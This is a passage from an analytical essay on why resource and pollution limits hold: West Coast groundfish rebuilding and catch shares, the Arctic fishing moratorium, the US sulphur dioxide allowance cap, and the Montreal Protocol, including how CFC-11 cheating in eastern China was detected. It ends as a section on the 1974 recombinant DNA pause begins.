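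Outsiders can sue the government over these duties. In 2001 a new assessment showed that darkblotched rockfish, one of the ten West Coast species, was in worse shape than regulators had thought and could no longer recover within ten years. The regulators therefore decided that the ten-year deadline did not apply, gave the species decades to recover, and raised the quota. NRDC sued, and in 2005 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not permit this.

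The official record under these rules is good but incomplete. NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Stocks 2024* reports that about 91% of stocks stayed within their annual limits that year, and that 51 stocks had recovered since 2000. Scientists could judge the size of only 263 of the 522 stocks the agency manages, and 42 of those 263 were still too small to support their maximum sustainable yield. The agency does not know whether the remaining stocks, about half the total, are depleted.

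### How the West Coast closed and reopened

In 2000 Commerce Secretary William Daley declared the West Coast groundfish fishery a disaster, which released federal relief money. Catches had averaged about 74,000 tons a year over the twenty years to the mid-1990s and then fell by more than half, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers Use Buyout Offer to Reel in West Coast Fishermen*. Regulators listed nine species as overfished between 1999 and 2002, according to Saving Seafood, an industry news service, and later listed a tenth.

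They cut the limits for these species almost to zero, including fish caught by accident. Depleted rockfish live among healthy species and trawl nets catch them together, so a boat that could land hardly any canary rockfish also had to leave much of the healthy fish around them. The government also closed nearly 52,000 square kilometres of ocean to groundfish trawlers, according to the environmental news site Mongabay. In 2003 it bought out 91 vessels and 239 permits for about $46 million.

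The remaining trawlers still shared one quota for each species, which encouraged every skipper to catch as much as possible before the others used it up. In 2011, catch shares replaced this system. Each permit holder now has a fixed portion of the year's total and can use it at any time or sell it. A skipper who catches too many protected rockfish uses up his own allowance and must buy more from someone else.

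A catch share works only if someone sees what comes up in the net. Otherwise, a skipper could throw the protected fish overboard and report nothing. So from 2011, every groundfish trawler had to carry an independent observer on every trip, and big vessels that stayed out overnight needed two. Tribal boats and non-trawl boats were exempt.

In October 2025 officials declared that yelloweye rockfish, the last of the ten, had recovered, which they had not expected until 2084. Greenly (2026) reports in *Oregon's yelloweye rockfish fishery to reopen after 25 years* that Oregon boats can keep and sell small amounts of yelloweye again from 2027.

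The original forecast was probably too pessimistic. Yelloweye is one of the slowest-growing fish off Oregon, and it is unlikely to recover 59 years ahead of a sound forecast just because boats leave it alone. Scientists also seem to have underestimated the quillback rockfish population. Regulators declared it overfished in 2023, using a 2021 assessment based on limited data, and restricted commercial and recreational fishing. Two years later, a draft assessment put California's quillback population above the target size, according to the California Ocean Protection Council's *New Quillback Rockfish Stock Assessment and Rapid State Response*.

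The mistaken forecast makes the decision to protect yelloweye more impressive, because regulators accepted the limit when they expected it to last for most of a century. At 5% interest, a dollar that arrives in 2084 was worth less than two cents in 2002, and no fishing company would have left yelloweye in the sea for that return. But the rebuilding law forced the limit on fishers.

### Who paid for the recovery

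The buyout used a reverse auction, in which owners named the price at which they would leave, and paid an average of about $500,000 a boat. The remaining fishers covered most of the cost of their competitors' exit, as a cartel might. They took on a $36 million loan to repay over 30 years through a fee on their landings, and Congress put in $10 million, according to *Can vessel buybacks pay off* (2017).

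The buyback loan carried interest of nearly 7%. By the time Congress ordered some relief, West Coast fishers had paid more than $38 million and still owed almost $20 million, according to the Monterey Bay Fisheries Trust's *West Coast fishermen score a big win with federal buyback loan relief*. The buyback fee is now 2.25% of the value of the groundfish that trawlers sell, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Pacific Coast Groundfish Buyback Program*.

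Trawlers pay another 3% of the value of their fish towards managing the fishery. Management costs 5.1%, and taxpayers cover the difference. Together, the two fees take $5.25 from every $100 of fish. The boats must also pay for observers, who cost hundreds of dollars a day, or, since 2025, for cameras, which cost thousands of dollars to install. "It's '1984' over here," a trawl fisher in Newport, Oregon, told Mongabay, although he accepted the reason for checking catches.

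About 40% of the West Coast fleet sold up or moved to Alaska. Those who stayed have more fish than they can easily sell, because demand has not grown as fast as the quotas, and a weak yen has cut the profit on sablefish exports to Japan. Kate Kauer of The Nature Conservancy, a charity that bought out some Californian trawlers, said that the fishery had seen conservation success but "not seen the economic success". Higher earnings for fishers therefore do not explain why the West Coast limits held.

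### Why limits on boats and days wear out

When Congress was considering the buyout, a critic from Taxpayers for Common Sense warned that the boats remaining after such schemes usually catch more, making the schemes useless. Limits on the number of boats or the days they may fish restrict effort, and skippers respond by improving whatever the rules don't restrict, such as engines, nets, sonar and satellite navigation. *On the creeping increase of vessels' fishing power* (Palomares and Pauly, 2019) puts the usual gain in fishing power at 2–4% a year. At 3%, a boat's fishing power doubles in about 24 years.

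The invented stock from the previous section can yield at most 100,000 tonnes a year. Suppose regulators allow 100 boats to fish it for 200 days a year each, which at first is exactly enough to catch 100,000 tonnes. They never change the rule, but each day's fishing becomes 3% more effective every year.

| Years under the rule | Days allowed | Worth in original days | Stock (tonnes) | That year's catch (tonnes) |
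|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 26,900 | 414,000 | 111,000 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 36,100 | 257,000 | 93,000 |
| 30 | 20,000 | 48,500 | 102,000 | 50,000 |

For 17 years the boats land more than their initial 100,000 tonnes, so the fishery looks healthy, but by the end of that time the stock has shrunk by almost two-fifths. To keep their rule working, the regulators would have to cut each boat's fishing days every year, from 200 at the start to 98 after 24 years.

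A limit on the catch itself avoids this problem, since a better boat only reaches the limit sooner. But a single limit for a whole fleet rewards whoever fishes fastest. Alaska's halibut boats raced so hard that by the early 1990s the season lasted only two or three days a year. Individual quotas began in 1995, and the season grew to about eight months.

New England's groundfish rules relied mainly on limiting days at sea until 2010, when catch limits became the main control. Most fishing trips carried no observer. In 2017 Carlos Rafael, who owned one of the region's largest fleets, pleaded guilty to mislabelling almost 800,000 pounds of fish to keep them from counting against his tighter quotas. Atlantic cod is still overfished, but poor enforcement is only part of the explanation because warmer water has also slowed its recovery.

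### Whether catch shares prevent collapse

The West Coast fishery alone cannot show how much catch shares contribute, because it also had closures, a buyout, observers and a strict law. *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) compared 11,135 fisheries worldwide from 1950 to 2003. Only 121 of them had catch shares. The study counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch fell to 10% of its historic high, according to Discover's *To Save the Fish in the Sea, Give Fishers a Financial Share*.

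Fisheries with catch shares were half as likely as those without to have collapsed by 2003, and those that had used them longest were in the best shape. The economic argument is that a fisher with a fixed share of every future catch gains when the stock grows, and so has a reason to protect it. Costello told reporters that a free-for-all race for fish leads to collapse.

Critics have questioned the use of catch as a measure, because it is a poor guide to how many fish there are. Yelloweye, for example, would have counted as collapsed throughout its recovery because boats were not allowed to land it. Critics have also questioned the comparison and the interpretation, because countries that adopt catch shares tend to be rich and well governed and might have looked after their fish anyway.

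In *Private Property and the Power of Magical Thinking*, Bollier objected to treating the result as proof of the "near-magical powers" of private property. The objection has some force. A catch share is a portion of a total catch limit that a regulator normally sets, so a study that compares fisheries with and without catch shares may partly measure the effect of a firm limit.

Two later studies addressed some of these problems. Essington (2010), in *Ecological indicators display reduced variation in North American catch share fisheries*, looked at 15 programmes and measured stock size and fishing rates as well as landings. The averages of most measures did not change after catch shares began. Boats threw fewer fish away, and catches and fishing rates varied less from year to year.

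In *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, Isaksen and Richter (2019) tried to separate the effect of catch shares, a form of property right, from differences between the countries that adopt them and those that don't. They compared how fisheries changed after adopting these rights with how others changed over the same years. They also estimated the effect using outside influences on adoption. Both methods suggested that property rights make collapse less likely, especially for valuable species, for species that reproduce quickly and where owners can sell their rights.

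The finding about fast-breeding species fits a 1973 result by the mathematician Colin Clark, who showed that an owner who cares only about profit may do best to fish a slow-growing stock down to nothing and invest the money. A catch share gives its holder little reason to let a fish like yelloweye recover, and protecting yelloweye required a legal duty.

Hilborn and colleagues (2020), in *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status*, compared management more broadly, using trends for stocks that scientists formally assess. These stocks supply about half of the world's reported marine catch, and on average they were growing and had reached their target levels. Regions with less developed management fished three times as hard and had half as many fish. This comparison also favours rich countries, which can afford assessments, and it does not separate catch shares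 from other controls.

### The rest of the world

The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) gives a gloomier overall picture because it includes many badly managed fisheries. According to the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies seafood, FAO's 2026 report counts 62.4% of marine stocks as sustainably fished, down from 64.5% (MSC, 2026). World Fishing reported the same earlier figure from FAO's 2025 review. The share of landings from sustainable stocks also fell, from 77.2% to 72.6%.

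Regional differences are much larger than the change over time. In the northeast Pacific, which includes Alaska and the West Coast, 89.3% of stocks are sustainable, compared with 45.7% in the Mediterranean and Black Sea. Mediterranean governments have mostly limited boats and fishing days, but many countries with different laws also share those waters, which makes any rule harder to enforce.

Manuel Barange, who directs FAO's fisheries division, blamed insufficient management more than illegal fishing. In Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026), he said that valuable fish such as tuna attract money for science and controls, while managing cheap fish such as Senegalese sardinella would be "financially crippling". Limits therefore tend to appear in fisheries valuable enough to fund them.

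The world's wild catch has stayed between 86 and 94 million tonnes a year since the late 1980s, according to FAO's *SOFIA 2026* (2026). Nobody set that ceiling, which FAO attributes to ecological limits and good management of some stocks. People did not settle for less seafood, because fish farms made up the difference and in 2024 produced more than 100 million tonnes of aquatic animals for the first time. That growth made it easier for shoppers to accept limits on wild fish.

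### A ban on fishing where nobody fished

In 2018, ten parties signed an agreement to keep commercial fishing boats out of the central Arctic Ocean before any had worked there. The parties are Canada, China, Denmark (for Greenland and the Faroe Islands), Iceland, Japan, Norway, Russia, South Korea, the United States and the European Union. The agreement took effect in June 2021 and covers about 2.8 million square kilometres of international waters around the North Pole.

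The parties promised not to let their ships fish there commercially until they know enough about the fish to manage them, and to study the ecosystem together in the meantime. The agreement runs for 16 years, to 2037, and then renews for five years at a time unless a party objects.

Pollock had already collapsed in the international waters of the Bering Sea, where there was no such agreement. The governments whose boats fished there signed a treaty only afterward, in 1994, and the fishery has never reopened. In 2009 the North Pacific council, which manages the Bering Sea cap, closed the American part of the Arctic to commercial fishing in advance.

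The incentives were unusually favourable. Ice and distance make the central Arctic expensive to fish, and an expedition that drifted with the ice in 2019 and 2020 found few fish there. No company had boats, loans or crews that depended on fishing there. The five coastal countries also had reason to keep foreign fleets away from their neighbouring waters, and most of the nations with large long-distance fleets joined the agreement.

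In the ten-country game described earlier, every country joins a treaty that requires almost no sacrifice, and this agreement is close to that case. Even so, each party gave up the chance to be first if the ice retreats and valuable fish move north. The agreement will be seriously tested if that happens before 2037, because it has no fines for countries that break it and any party can block its renewal.

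### The loosening since 2025

In April 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order to "unburden" American fisheries of regulation, citing the country's heavy reliance on imported seafood. NOAA Fisheries' *Administration Commercial Fishing Industry Wins* reports that the agency has "removed red tape, reversed decades-old closures, and maximized harvest quotas", and that the higher limits are based on the best available science.

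| Change | Size | Gain that NOAA Fisheries estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic mackerel quota | Up nearly 1,200% | $16 million if boats catch it all |
| Atlantic bluefin tuna quota (proposed) | Up 17% | $2.6 million |
| West Coast petrale sole, canary rockfish and shortspine thornyhead limits, 2026 | Up 11%, 9.5% and 9% | None given |
| Papahānaumokuākea marine monument, northwest of Hawaii, reopened | 442,781 square miles | About $3.5 million a year for longline boats, and over $1 million for bottom fishing |
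| Waters around Johnston Atoll, Wake and Jarvis islands, reopened from 50 miles out | 310,000 square nautical miles | More tuna for American Samoa's cannery |

Some of these increases are what the rebuilding law was meant to achieve. Petrale sole and canary rockfish were among the ten depleted West Coast species, and boats can now catch more of them because the fish came back. The mackerel increase is harder to defend, since NRDC still lists the stock as overfished in 2026. The percentage increase is so large partly because the old quota was tiny, and the 2006 rule still forbids any catch limit above the scientists' advice.

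The closures had no such protection. Presidents created the marine monuments by proclamation, so another president could reopen them the same way. By the government's figures, the Papahānaumokuākea closure cost longline boats about $8 a year for each square mile. Despite that low cost, the closure ended when the government changed. The case for reopening the waters around the remote islands is stronger, because the cannery provides 84% of private-sector jobs in American Samoa.

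Monitoring is also under pressure. NOAA Fisheries has asked the New England council to drop a rule that made herring boats pay for observers. Herring companies had challenged that rule up to the Supreme Court, which used the case in 2024 to end courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws. The West Coast council, facing complaints about costs, scheduled a March 2026 vote on loosening its monitoring.

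Critics worry most about whether NOAA Fisheries can do its job. Moore reports in *Recent Trends Impacting U.S. Fisheries and American Seafood*, written for the campaign group Ocean Conservancy, that the agency lost nearly 600 staff and that its Alaska science centre lost half its workforce. The rule that catch limits may not exceed scientific advice protects fish only if someone produces the advice and closes the season on time.

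In 2024 recreational boats caught more than double their quota of greater amberjack, which had been overfished for decades, so the season for private anglers should have stayed closed in September 2025. The agency did not issue the closure in time, and people caught amberjack for nearly a month.

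## Pollution caps: whether they held because they were cheap

The 1990 cap on sulphur dioxide restricted a by-product nobody wanted and left households with as much electricity as before, whereas an amberjack quota leaves anglers with fewer fish. The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricted chemicals that most buyers of refrigerators and spray cans had never heard of. Both limits have held for decades, and neither turned out to cost much. That fits the view that limits last only when they are cheap, unless the people who accepted them expected higher costs or the limits themselves made the alternatives cheap.

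### A ceiling on sulphur dioxide

Coal contains sulphur, which turns into sulphur dioxide when it burns. In the air the gas forms acid, which falls with the rain and damages lakes and forests. In the 1970s the US government limited sulphur dioxide in the air around each power plant. To comply, power companies built more than 400 tall chimneys, which made the acid rain worse by carrying the gas downwind, sometimes for hundreds of miles.

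In 1990 Congress limited total sulfur dioxide emissions instead, aiming to cut them by 10 million US tons (about 907 kilograms each) a year from their 1980 level. The law covered the 263 most polluting generating units from 1995 and nearly every power station that burned fossil fuel from 2000. The final cap, in force since 2010, is 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what power stations emitted in 1980, according to the *Progress Report* (2022) of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

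When Congress capped sulfur dioxide emissions, nobody had credible estimates of the benefits of different caps, according to *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012). The drafters looked for the "elbow" of the cost curve, the point after which each further ton becomes much more expensive to remove. They also wanted a reduction large enough to please environmental groups and keep a campaign promise by George H. W. Bush. So they based the acceptable level of pollution largely on how much they could remove cheaply.

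### How allowance trading works

An allowance is a permit to emit one ton. Each year the government gives power companies a fixed number of free allowances, and at the end of the year each company must hand back one for every ton it emitted. A company with too few can buy more, and one with too many can sell or save the extras.

In a hypothetical example, two plants each emit 30,000 tons of a gas a year, and the government caps their total at 40,000. Plant A can cut its emissions for $150 a ton by switching to cleaner coal. Plant B would have to install scrubbers, which remove the gas from the smoke, at $500 a ton.

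| | Plant A | Plant B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions before the cap (tons) | 30,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Allowances received | 20,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Cut without trading (tons) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Cost without trading | $1.5 million | $5 million | $6.5 million |
| Cut with trading (tons) | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Cost of cutting with trading | $3 million | $0 | $3 million |
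| 10,000 allowances sold at $300 each | Receives $3 million | Pays $3 million | – |
| Final cost | $0 | $3 million | $3 million |

The plants emit 40,000 tons with or without trading, but trading cuts the total cost by more than half and leaves both companies better off. Plant B does not reduce its pollution at all, which is why some people objected to selling "rights to pollute".

In 1995, the programme's first year, companies emitted 40% less than the law allowed, according to the economist Burtraw (1996). They saved the spare allowances and used them later, which is why power stations could legally emit 10.6 million tons in 2001, well above the final cap.

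Each large plant must run instruments in its chimney that measure the gas continuously and report to EPA. A company that emits more than its allowances cover pays a fine for each excess ton, set at $2,000 in 1990 and raised with inflation since, and loses one allowance per excess ton from the next year's supply. In the mid-1990s, an allowance for one ton cost around $100, far less than the fine. Burtraw found almost complete compliance without any enforcement action.

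Power stations were much easier to check than the West Coast trawlers, which needed an observer on every trip. A power station stays in one place, and one set of instruments measures everything it emits.

### What the cap cost

Between 1990 and 2004, yearly emissions fell from 15.9 to 10.2 million tons, although coal-fired stations produced 25% more electricity. Emissions fell to 8.95 million tons in 2007, three years before the final cap took full effect.

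Around 1990, EPA forecast that the full programme would cost roughly $2 billion to $6 billion a year, and some industry forecasts were higher. The later estimates that Schmalensee and Stavins collected range from $0.5 billion to $2 billion a year. Americans were spending more than $200 billion a year on electricity by 2000, so even $2 billion a year added less than 1% to their bills.

Some studies in 1990 had estimated that the benefits would about equal the costs. Later estimates put the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, at least thirty times the costs. The law was meant to reduce acid rain, but more than 95% of the benefits came from reducing the fine particles that sulphur dioxide forms in the air people breathe. Researchers learned during the 1990s how many people such particles kill. The lakes and forests have recovered much more slowly than expected.

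The main losers were miners of high-sulphur coal in the Midwest and Appalachia. Congress tried to protect them by rewarding companies that installed scrubbers early, because a plant with a scrubber can keep burning local coal.

Congress therefore accepted a limit that it expected to cost billions, even though the benefits looked no larger than the cost. The Senate passed the law 89–11 and the House 401–21. The votes are some evidence of willingness to pay, but the expected cost was only 1–3% of what people spent on electricity, and the law spread it over tens of millions of customers.

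### Cheap coal from Wyoming

Much of the saving came from cheaper rail freight. The cheapest low-sulphur coal in the United States lies in the Powder River Basin of Wyoming and Montana, far from most coal-fired power stations. Until the late 1970s a federal commission set railway freight rates. Laws passed in 1976 and 1980 let the railways set their own, and the average cost of shipping this coal to Midwestern power stations fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993.

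Many plants then had a reason to switch coal whether or not Congress acted. Emissions from the stations that the programme would cover first were already falling between 1985 and 1993. When the programme began, 52% of these units complied mainly by switching or blending coal, and they accounted for 59% of the reduction. About 10% installed scrubbers, which accounted for 28%. Schmalensee and Stavins report an estimate that about a third of the early reduction would have happened anyway because of the railways, and that the trading programme caused the rest.

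In the two-plant example, cheaper freight might lower plant A's cost of cutting emissions from $150 a ton to nothing. Plant A would then cut its emissions without any law, but the cap would seem to have worked perfectly.

The remaining two-thirds are harder to dismiss as luck. Eastern boilers burned a different type of coal, and engineers had to find inexpensive ways to adapt them. They would have had no reason to look if the law had ordered every plant to install scrubbers. The low cost was therefore partly luck and partly a result of how Congress wrote the limit.

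Trading may deserve less credit than it usually gets. Earlier studies estimated that it saved 15% to 90% compared with more prescriptive rules. In 2018 the economist Ron Chan and colleagues compared actual costs in 2002 with those of a uniform standard that would have cut emissions by the same amount, and put the saving at only about $200 million a year. They also calculated that trading had moved emissions from western plants to eastern ones, where more people live downwind, and that this did about $2.4 billion of extra harm to health. Schmalensee and Stavins had reported that trading caused no significant pollution "hot spots". Both findings can be right, because small increases in exposure across a large population can cause a lot of harm in total.

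### How the allowances became worthless

Congress had fixed the cap in the law and given EPA no power to lower it. By the late 1990s the agency knew the particles were killing people and that much deeper cuts would be worth the money. George W. Bush asked Congress for a tighter cap in 2002, but the proposal never left committee.

EPA then tried to tighten the cap by regulation. In May 2005 it issued a rule that would have required plants in many eastern states to hand in extra allowances for every ton, starting in 2010. Companies could save allowances for use under the new rule and expected them to become scarce, so the price rose to more than $1,200 in 2005. North Carolina, other states and several power companies sued. On 11 July 2008 a federal appeals court struck the rule down because national trading could not guarantee that each state would stop polluting its neighbours, as the Clean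 Air Act requires. The price fell from $315 to $115 that day.

| Year | Power-station emissions (million tons) | Allowance price at EPA's auction |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 10.2 | $273 |
| 2005 | 10.2 | $703 |
| 2008 | 7.6 | $390 |
| 2009 | 5.7 | $70 |
| 2012 | 3.3 | $0.56 |

An allowance's price measures the cost of removing one more ton when the cap is what limits emissions, not how clean the air is. Emissions kept falling because companies had already built scrubbers to prepare for the 2005 rule, which the court left in place until EPA could replace it. The replacement set a separate limit for each state and allowed little trading between them. Cheap natural gas was also displacing coal. Together, these took emissions far below 8.95 million tons, so nobody needed a national allowance.

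The price of complying with the sulphur cap rose sharply once, and companies still complied because the government could enforce the cap. In 2005 an allowance cost more than ten times as much as it had in the mid-1990s, but the fine had by then risen to about $3,000 a ton, so complying was still much cheaper than breaking the law.

### From spray cans to Montreal

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) became popular as refrigerants because the alternatives were flammable or toxic. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, insulating foam and, above all, spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where they release chlorine that destroys ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Researchers had estimated in 1971 that losing 1% of the ozone would cause 7,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year.

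*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reports that American shoppers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half before the government required anything. In 1978 the EPA banned CFCs in nonessential sprays, and production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95%. People gave up something they used, which is rare in these cases, but the sacrifice was small because pumps and roll-on sticks did the same job.

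European governments refused to follow the United States in banning CFC sprays. Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries was one of the world's largest CFC makers and exported much of what it made. In 1983 the United States proposed a worldwide ban on the sprays, which would have cost it almost nothing because it had already banned them. The Europeans suggested limiting the capacity to make CFCs, which suited them because their factories had plenty of spare capacity. The talks made no progress until 1985, when British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since the late 1950s.

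In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It froze their CFC use at the 1986 level from 1989 and required cuts of 20% and then 50% by the end of the 1990s. It would take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's use, so no country risked cutting alone.

The parties also banned imports of CFCs from countries that stayed out, and later banned imports of refrigerators and other products containing them. A country that refused to join would lose customers. Members had an incentive to impose the bans, which stopped outsiders from undercutting their factories.

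Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, but China and India, which expected to use far more refrigerators, refused to join until richer countries offered to pay the extra cost of avoiding CFCs. In 1990 the parties set up a fund for this, and both countries joined soon afterwards. The parties also replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996.

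### What the United States expected to gain

Barrett and Sunstein both explain American enthusiasm for the Montreal Protocol by the country's own interests. Barrett's book *Environment and Statecraft* used EPA estimates from the 1980s of what the treaty was worth to Americans. Sunstein compared them with estimates for the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

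| Agreement | Cost to the US | Benefit to the US if every party complied | Benefit to the US if it acted alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal (1985 dollars) | $21 billion | $3,575 billion | $1,363 billion |
| Kyoto (1990 dollars) | $325 billion | $12 billion | Almost nothing |

A dollar spent on the Montreal cuts returned Americans about $170 if every country complied and $65 if no other country did. A dollar spent on Kyoto returned less than four cents even with full compliance. The benefits of Montreal were mostly avoided skin cancers, and EPA estimated that the cuts would prevent more than five million deaths by 2165. The value of such distant benefits depends heavily on the discount rate, and EPA used a low one. Even so, the benefits of acting alone could have been sixty times smaller and still have covered the cost. In 1987, a separate analysis by White House economists found that the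 benefits far exceeded the costs even by industry's estimates, which settled an argument within the Reagan administration.

Sunstein concludes that the biggest CFC users gained by cutting their use regardless of what others did, so the ozone problem was not a trap like the one in the ten-country game. That is less true of small countries. Suppose a country had one sixty-fifth of America's population and CFC use. In 1987 that meant about 3.7 million people, slightly more than Ireland had. Its cuts would cost one sixty-fifth as much as America's, or $0.32 billion. But they would keep only one sixty-fifth as much CFC out of the air and protect only one sixty-fifth as many people. The gain would therefore be $1,363 billion divided by 65 twice, which is also $0.32 billion. Any smaller country would lose by acting alone. Poor countries, even large ones, were in a similar position because they had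 more urgent needs and so valued distant health benefits less.

The United States also depended on other countries' actions for more than three-fifths of its expected benefit. So the treaty changed the behaviour of countries that would have held back, while the largest user had little reason to leave it.

### Whether the substitutes came before the treaty

The cost estimates assumed that industry would find a replacement for CFCs. DuPont, an American company and the largest CFC producer, fought controls for years, and one of its executives told a Senate panel that the ozone depletion theory was "purely speculative". But in 1986 it came out in favour of an international freeze. European officials suspected that American firms "had secretly developed substitutes" and that they wanted a treaty that would force the world to buy them.

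If the Europeans were right, the treaty only formalized a change that was already profitable. Sunstein says the reasons are still unclear, but thinks that progress on substitutes, the hope of selling them, worries about public relations, and the low profits on CFCs probably played a part.

The dates suggest that low cost is not the whole explanation. DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when the threat of regulation faded, and resumed in 1986. That year it said it could have some ready in about five years, but that neither the market nor the law gave customers a reason to pay for them. HFC-134a, the chemical that later replaced CFCs in refrigerators, had been known for decades, but it cost several times as much to make, nobody had finished testing it for toxicity, and no commercial plant made it until about 1990. Even after endorsing the treaty, DuPont resisted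 a full phase-out until March 1988, when a panel of scientists reported that ozone was thinning well beyond Antarctica.

DuPont knew which chemicals to try before 1987 but had no product to sell. The treaty and the prospect of tighter limits gave the company a market. The 1978 ban on sprays had given American firms a head start, so they had less to lose than their European rivals. Self-interest explains DuPont's support quite well, but earlier regulation had helped create that interest.

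Industries that had no substitute to sell also found cheap ways to stop using CFCs. Electronics makers had called CFCs essential for cleaning circuit boards. Once they had a deadline, many switched to water-based cleaners or changed their soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. The Canadian telephone manufacturer Northern Telecom reported spending about $1 million on the change and saving about $4 million.

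### Finding a cheat from the air

Every country was supposed to have stopped making CFCs for ordinary use by 2010. CFC-11, which makes the bubbles in insulating foam, was the best test of whether they had.

Scientists can calculate global CFC-11 emissions from measurements of the atmosphere. In 2012 the atmosphere held roughly 5.4 million tonnes of it. Sunlight in the stratosphere destroys about 2% of that each year, a little over 100,000 tonnes. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, about 50,000 tonnes must have been released that year. Some emissions were expected, because old refrigerators and foam leak for decades.

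After 2012 the decline slowed by about half. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported that changes in the winds explained part of this, but that annual emissions had also risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, even though countries were reporting almost no production. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which indicated that the source was in the north, and other pollutants in the air samples from Hawaii pointed to eastern Asia.

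In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues traced an increase in CFC-11 emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mostly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for 40–60% of the global rise. They used weather models to work out the source of CFC-11 spikes recorded at two monitoring stations downwind of China, on the Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. They could not locate the rest of the rise because no station was in a position to detect it.

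The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 firms admitted using CFC-11. It was cheaper than the legal alternative, which was becoming scarce because China was phasing it out under the same treaty that banned CFC-11. These firms broke the rule when keeping it became more expensive, as we would expect if limits hold only when they pay.

The Chinese government inspected factories, destroyed illegal equipment and tightened its testing for CFC-11. By 2019 annual global emissions of the gas had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes, and those from eastern China had returned to their earlier level. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had imposed no penalty. A reputation for cheating would have harmed China far more than protecting small foam factories would have helped it. In 1999 the treaty's fund had also agreed to pay China $150 million to close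 its CFC plants.

### The ozone layer in 2026

The treaty's Ozone Secretariat reports that countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme assess the results every four years. In 2022 they expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of December.

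The ozone hole's size in a single year is weak evidence of a trend. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was one of the weakest in more than two decades. The 2026 hole averaged about 25 million square kilometres, the seventh-largest in 48 years of records, because the winds around Antarctica were unusually strong. According to NOAA (2026), it would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000.

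A treaty exemption for ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials is slowing the ozone layer's recovery. The drafters allowed it because they assumed that only 0.5% of these chemicals would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that more escapes. The leaks could delay full recovery by about seven years, according to Scientific Frontline's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026).

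Detection may be getting harder. WMO has warned that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). When the parties met in Kigali in November 2026, they could not agree on how to run new stations in the regions that have few. As happened with CFC-11, the air contains more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, than countries' reports can explain. The parties discussed this mismatch but only encouraged members to share their measurements. They did agree on $695 million for poorer countries for 2027 to 2029, down from $965 million in the previous three-year budget, and $335 million of the new total is unspent money from earlier years.

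### A cap that was expensive

Carbon dioxide is also a by-product, but no cheap ingredient can replace the fossil fuels that produce it. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer replying to Sunstein, stressed that far more activities cause climate change and that the cuts must be much deeper. Orszag and Dinan (2008), of the Congressional Budget Office, argued that a worldwide trading scheme would lower the total bill but would be much less likely to change which countries gain most. In the United States, the House of Representatives passed a carbon cap modelled on the sulphur programme by 219 votes to 212 in 2009, but the Senate gave up on its own version a year later. The European Union adopted a carbon trading system in 2003, and by 2024 the power stations and factories it covers emitted about half as much as in 2005. Cheaper wind and solar power helped, and for years the EU gave factories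 most of their allowances free, but companies have had to pay €60 or more per tonne for long periods. Costly caps can therefore hold where a government can enforce them. Agreements between governments have a worse record. The latest UN climate talks, in Antalya in November 2026, failed to agree on a proposed pact, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

The United States has kept its sulphur cap while retreating from limits on carbon. It left the Paris climate agreement for the second time in January 2026. A month later EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the basis for its carbon limits on cars and trucks. States and environmental groups have sued. Breaking the sulphur rules carries a fine of about $5,200 a ton in 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Hikes Fines for Polluting Power Plants* (2025). But power stations were emitting less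 than a million tons a year by the early 2020s, so the cap alone would let them emit about ten times as much. Only Congress can raise the cap, and power companies have no reason to ask it to.

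## Recombinant DNA: whether the pause was restraint or delay

In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments. Unlike Congress, which could fine a power company that broke the sulphur cap, they could not punish anyone who refused. No accident had happened, and they did not know how great the danger was. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. But the pause lasted only seven months, and by the early 1980s the federal rules that replaced it were light for most laboratories. The biologists may have accepted a limit, or they may simply have waited until they could carry on.

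### Joining DNA from different species

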